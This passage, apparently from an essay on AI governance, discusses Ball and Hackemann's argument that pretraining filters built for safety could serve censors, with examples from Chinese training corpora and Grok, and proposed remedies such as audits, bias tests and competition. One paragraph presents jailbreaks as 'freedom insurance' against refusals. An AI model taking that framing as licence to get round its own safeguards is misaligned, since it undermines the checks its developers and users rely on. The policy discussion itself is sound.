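A developer who can remove knowledge of virology from a model can also remove knowledge of a massacre, an opposition party or a religious minority. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that safety methods work equally well whatever values their user chooses. They worry about governments that can compel developers to cooperate, and developers who use their models to promote their own interests or politics.

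The *Financial Times* has reported that Chinese companies filter out text containing keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper has also built a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship can also affect models that the censor doesn't control. Western models have given censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the available training text.

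Censoring a model through pretraining is expensive because it requires control of the training process, skilled staff and a great deal of computation. Adding a hidden instruction to the finished model costs almost nothing. Ball and Hackemann report that such an instruction apparently shifted Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, towards his political views. They acknowledge that a government can also ban a model. Since censors have these easier options, most of them don't need a better pretraining filter.

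A pretraining filter would, however, give a censor more durable results than refusals. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is being withheld, and may get round it with a jailbreak. Ball and Hackemann describe the view that jailbreaks are "freedom insurance" for people living under repressive governments. But a jailbreak can't recover an event that the model never read about. The user would have to supply the missing information in the prompt, and might not know that anything was missing. Filtering is attractive as a safeguard against weapons makers because it resists tampering, but this would also make it harder for a historian to learn about censored events from the model.

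Better classifiers could add to the danger because they can remove a viewpoint expressed in many different words, whereas keyword filters remove specific names or events. Building such a classifier used to require more expertise, but Ball and Hackemann note that language models are making it easier. Rathi and Radford's success with crude labels from a language model also suggests this.

Ball and Hackemann don't want safety research to stop. They consider it clear misuse to apply these methods in ways that violate internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users. By that standard, removing instructions for a nerve agent is easy to defend, but removing text about AI is harder, because an AI company could also be removing criticism of itself if it adopted Tice and colleagues' experimental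 blocklist, which covers every document naming OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Published rules, outside review and vetted users

Ball and Hackemann's first remedy is for developers to release their policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. They suggest extending the disclosures that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to make to authorities. For a pretraining filter, useful disclosures would include the subjects removed, the share of text lost and a sample of the filter's mistakes. A complete blocklist for biological weapons might help an attacker decide what to look for, so a developer could show that list only to auditors and publish the rest.

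Auditors can do little about a developer outside the reach of the law, or a government that is the censor. For these cases, Ball and Hackemann propose standard tests that measure political bias and missing information without the developer's help. Existing tests cover narrow areas, such as Chinese censorship or historical figures. Filtering makes such tests harder to design because testers have to guess what a developer removed. A model could also give a wrong answer for reasons other than filtering, so testers would need to compare it with others of similar ability.

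They also argue for competition, so that people who distrust one model can use another. Competition protects well against political censorship but weakens a weapons filter, because someone looking for censored history, or for a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, needs only one model that contains it. Competition can also affect a developer's standards. Reflection rates Beam's risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Under that standard, each unfiltered release makes the next one easier to justify.

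Giving vetted users a less filtered model would address the complaint that filtering deprives scientists and security researchers of knowledge they need. Ball and Hackemann don't propose this, and it would be a poor answer to censorship. It's reasonable to ask a virologist to prove that she works at a laboratory, but citizens shouldn't have to apply to their government for a model trained on information about its crimes. Vetting also gives more power to whoever approves the applications, so rejected applicants would need a way to appeal to someone else.

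The case for letting developers decide alone is weakest where a filter covers politics, history or criticism of the developer. Deciding what to filter is easier for dangerous pathogens, because governments already publish lists of them. EvolutionaryScale used the US list of select agents when it chose what to leave out of ESM3-open. Scientists can challenge such a list, and auditors can check whether a filter follows it. No comparable list exists for offensive fiction or unsettling stories about AI, and developers currently use their own judgement to decide which of these to leave out of training.
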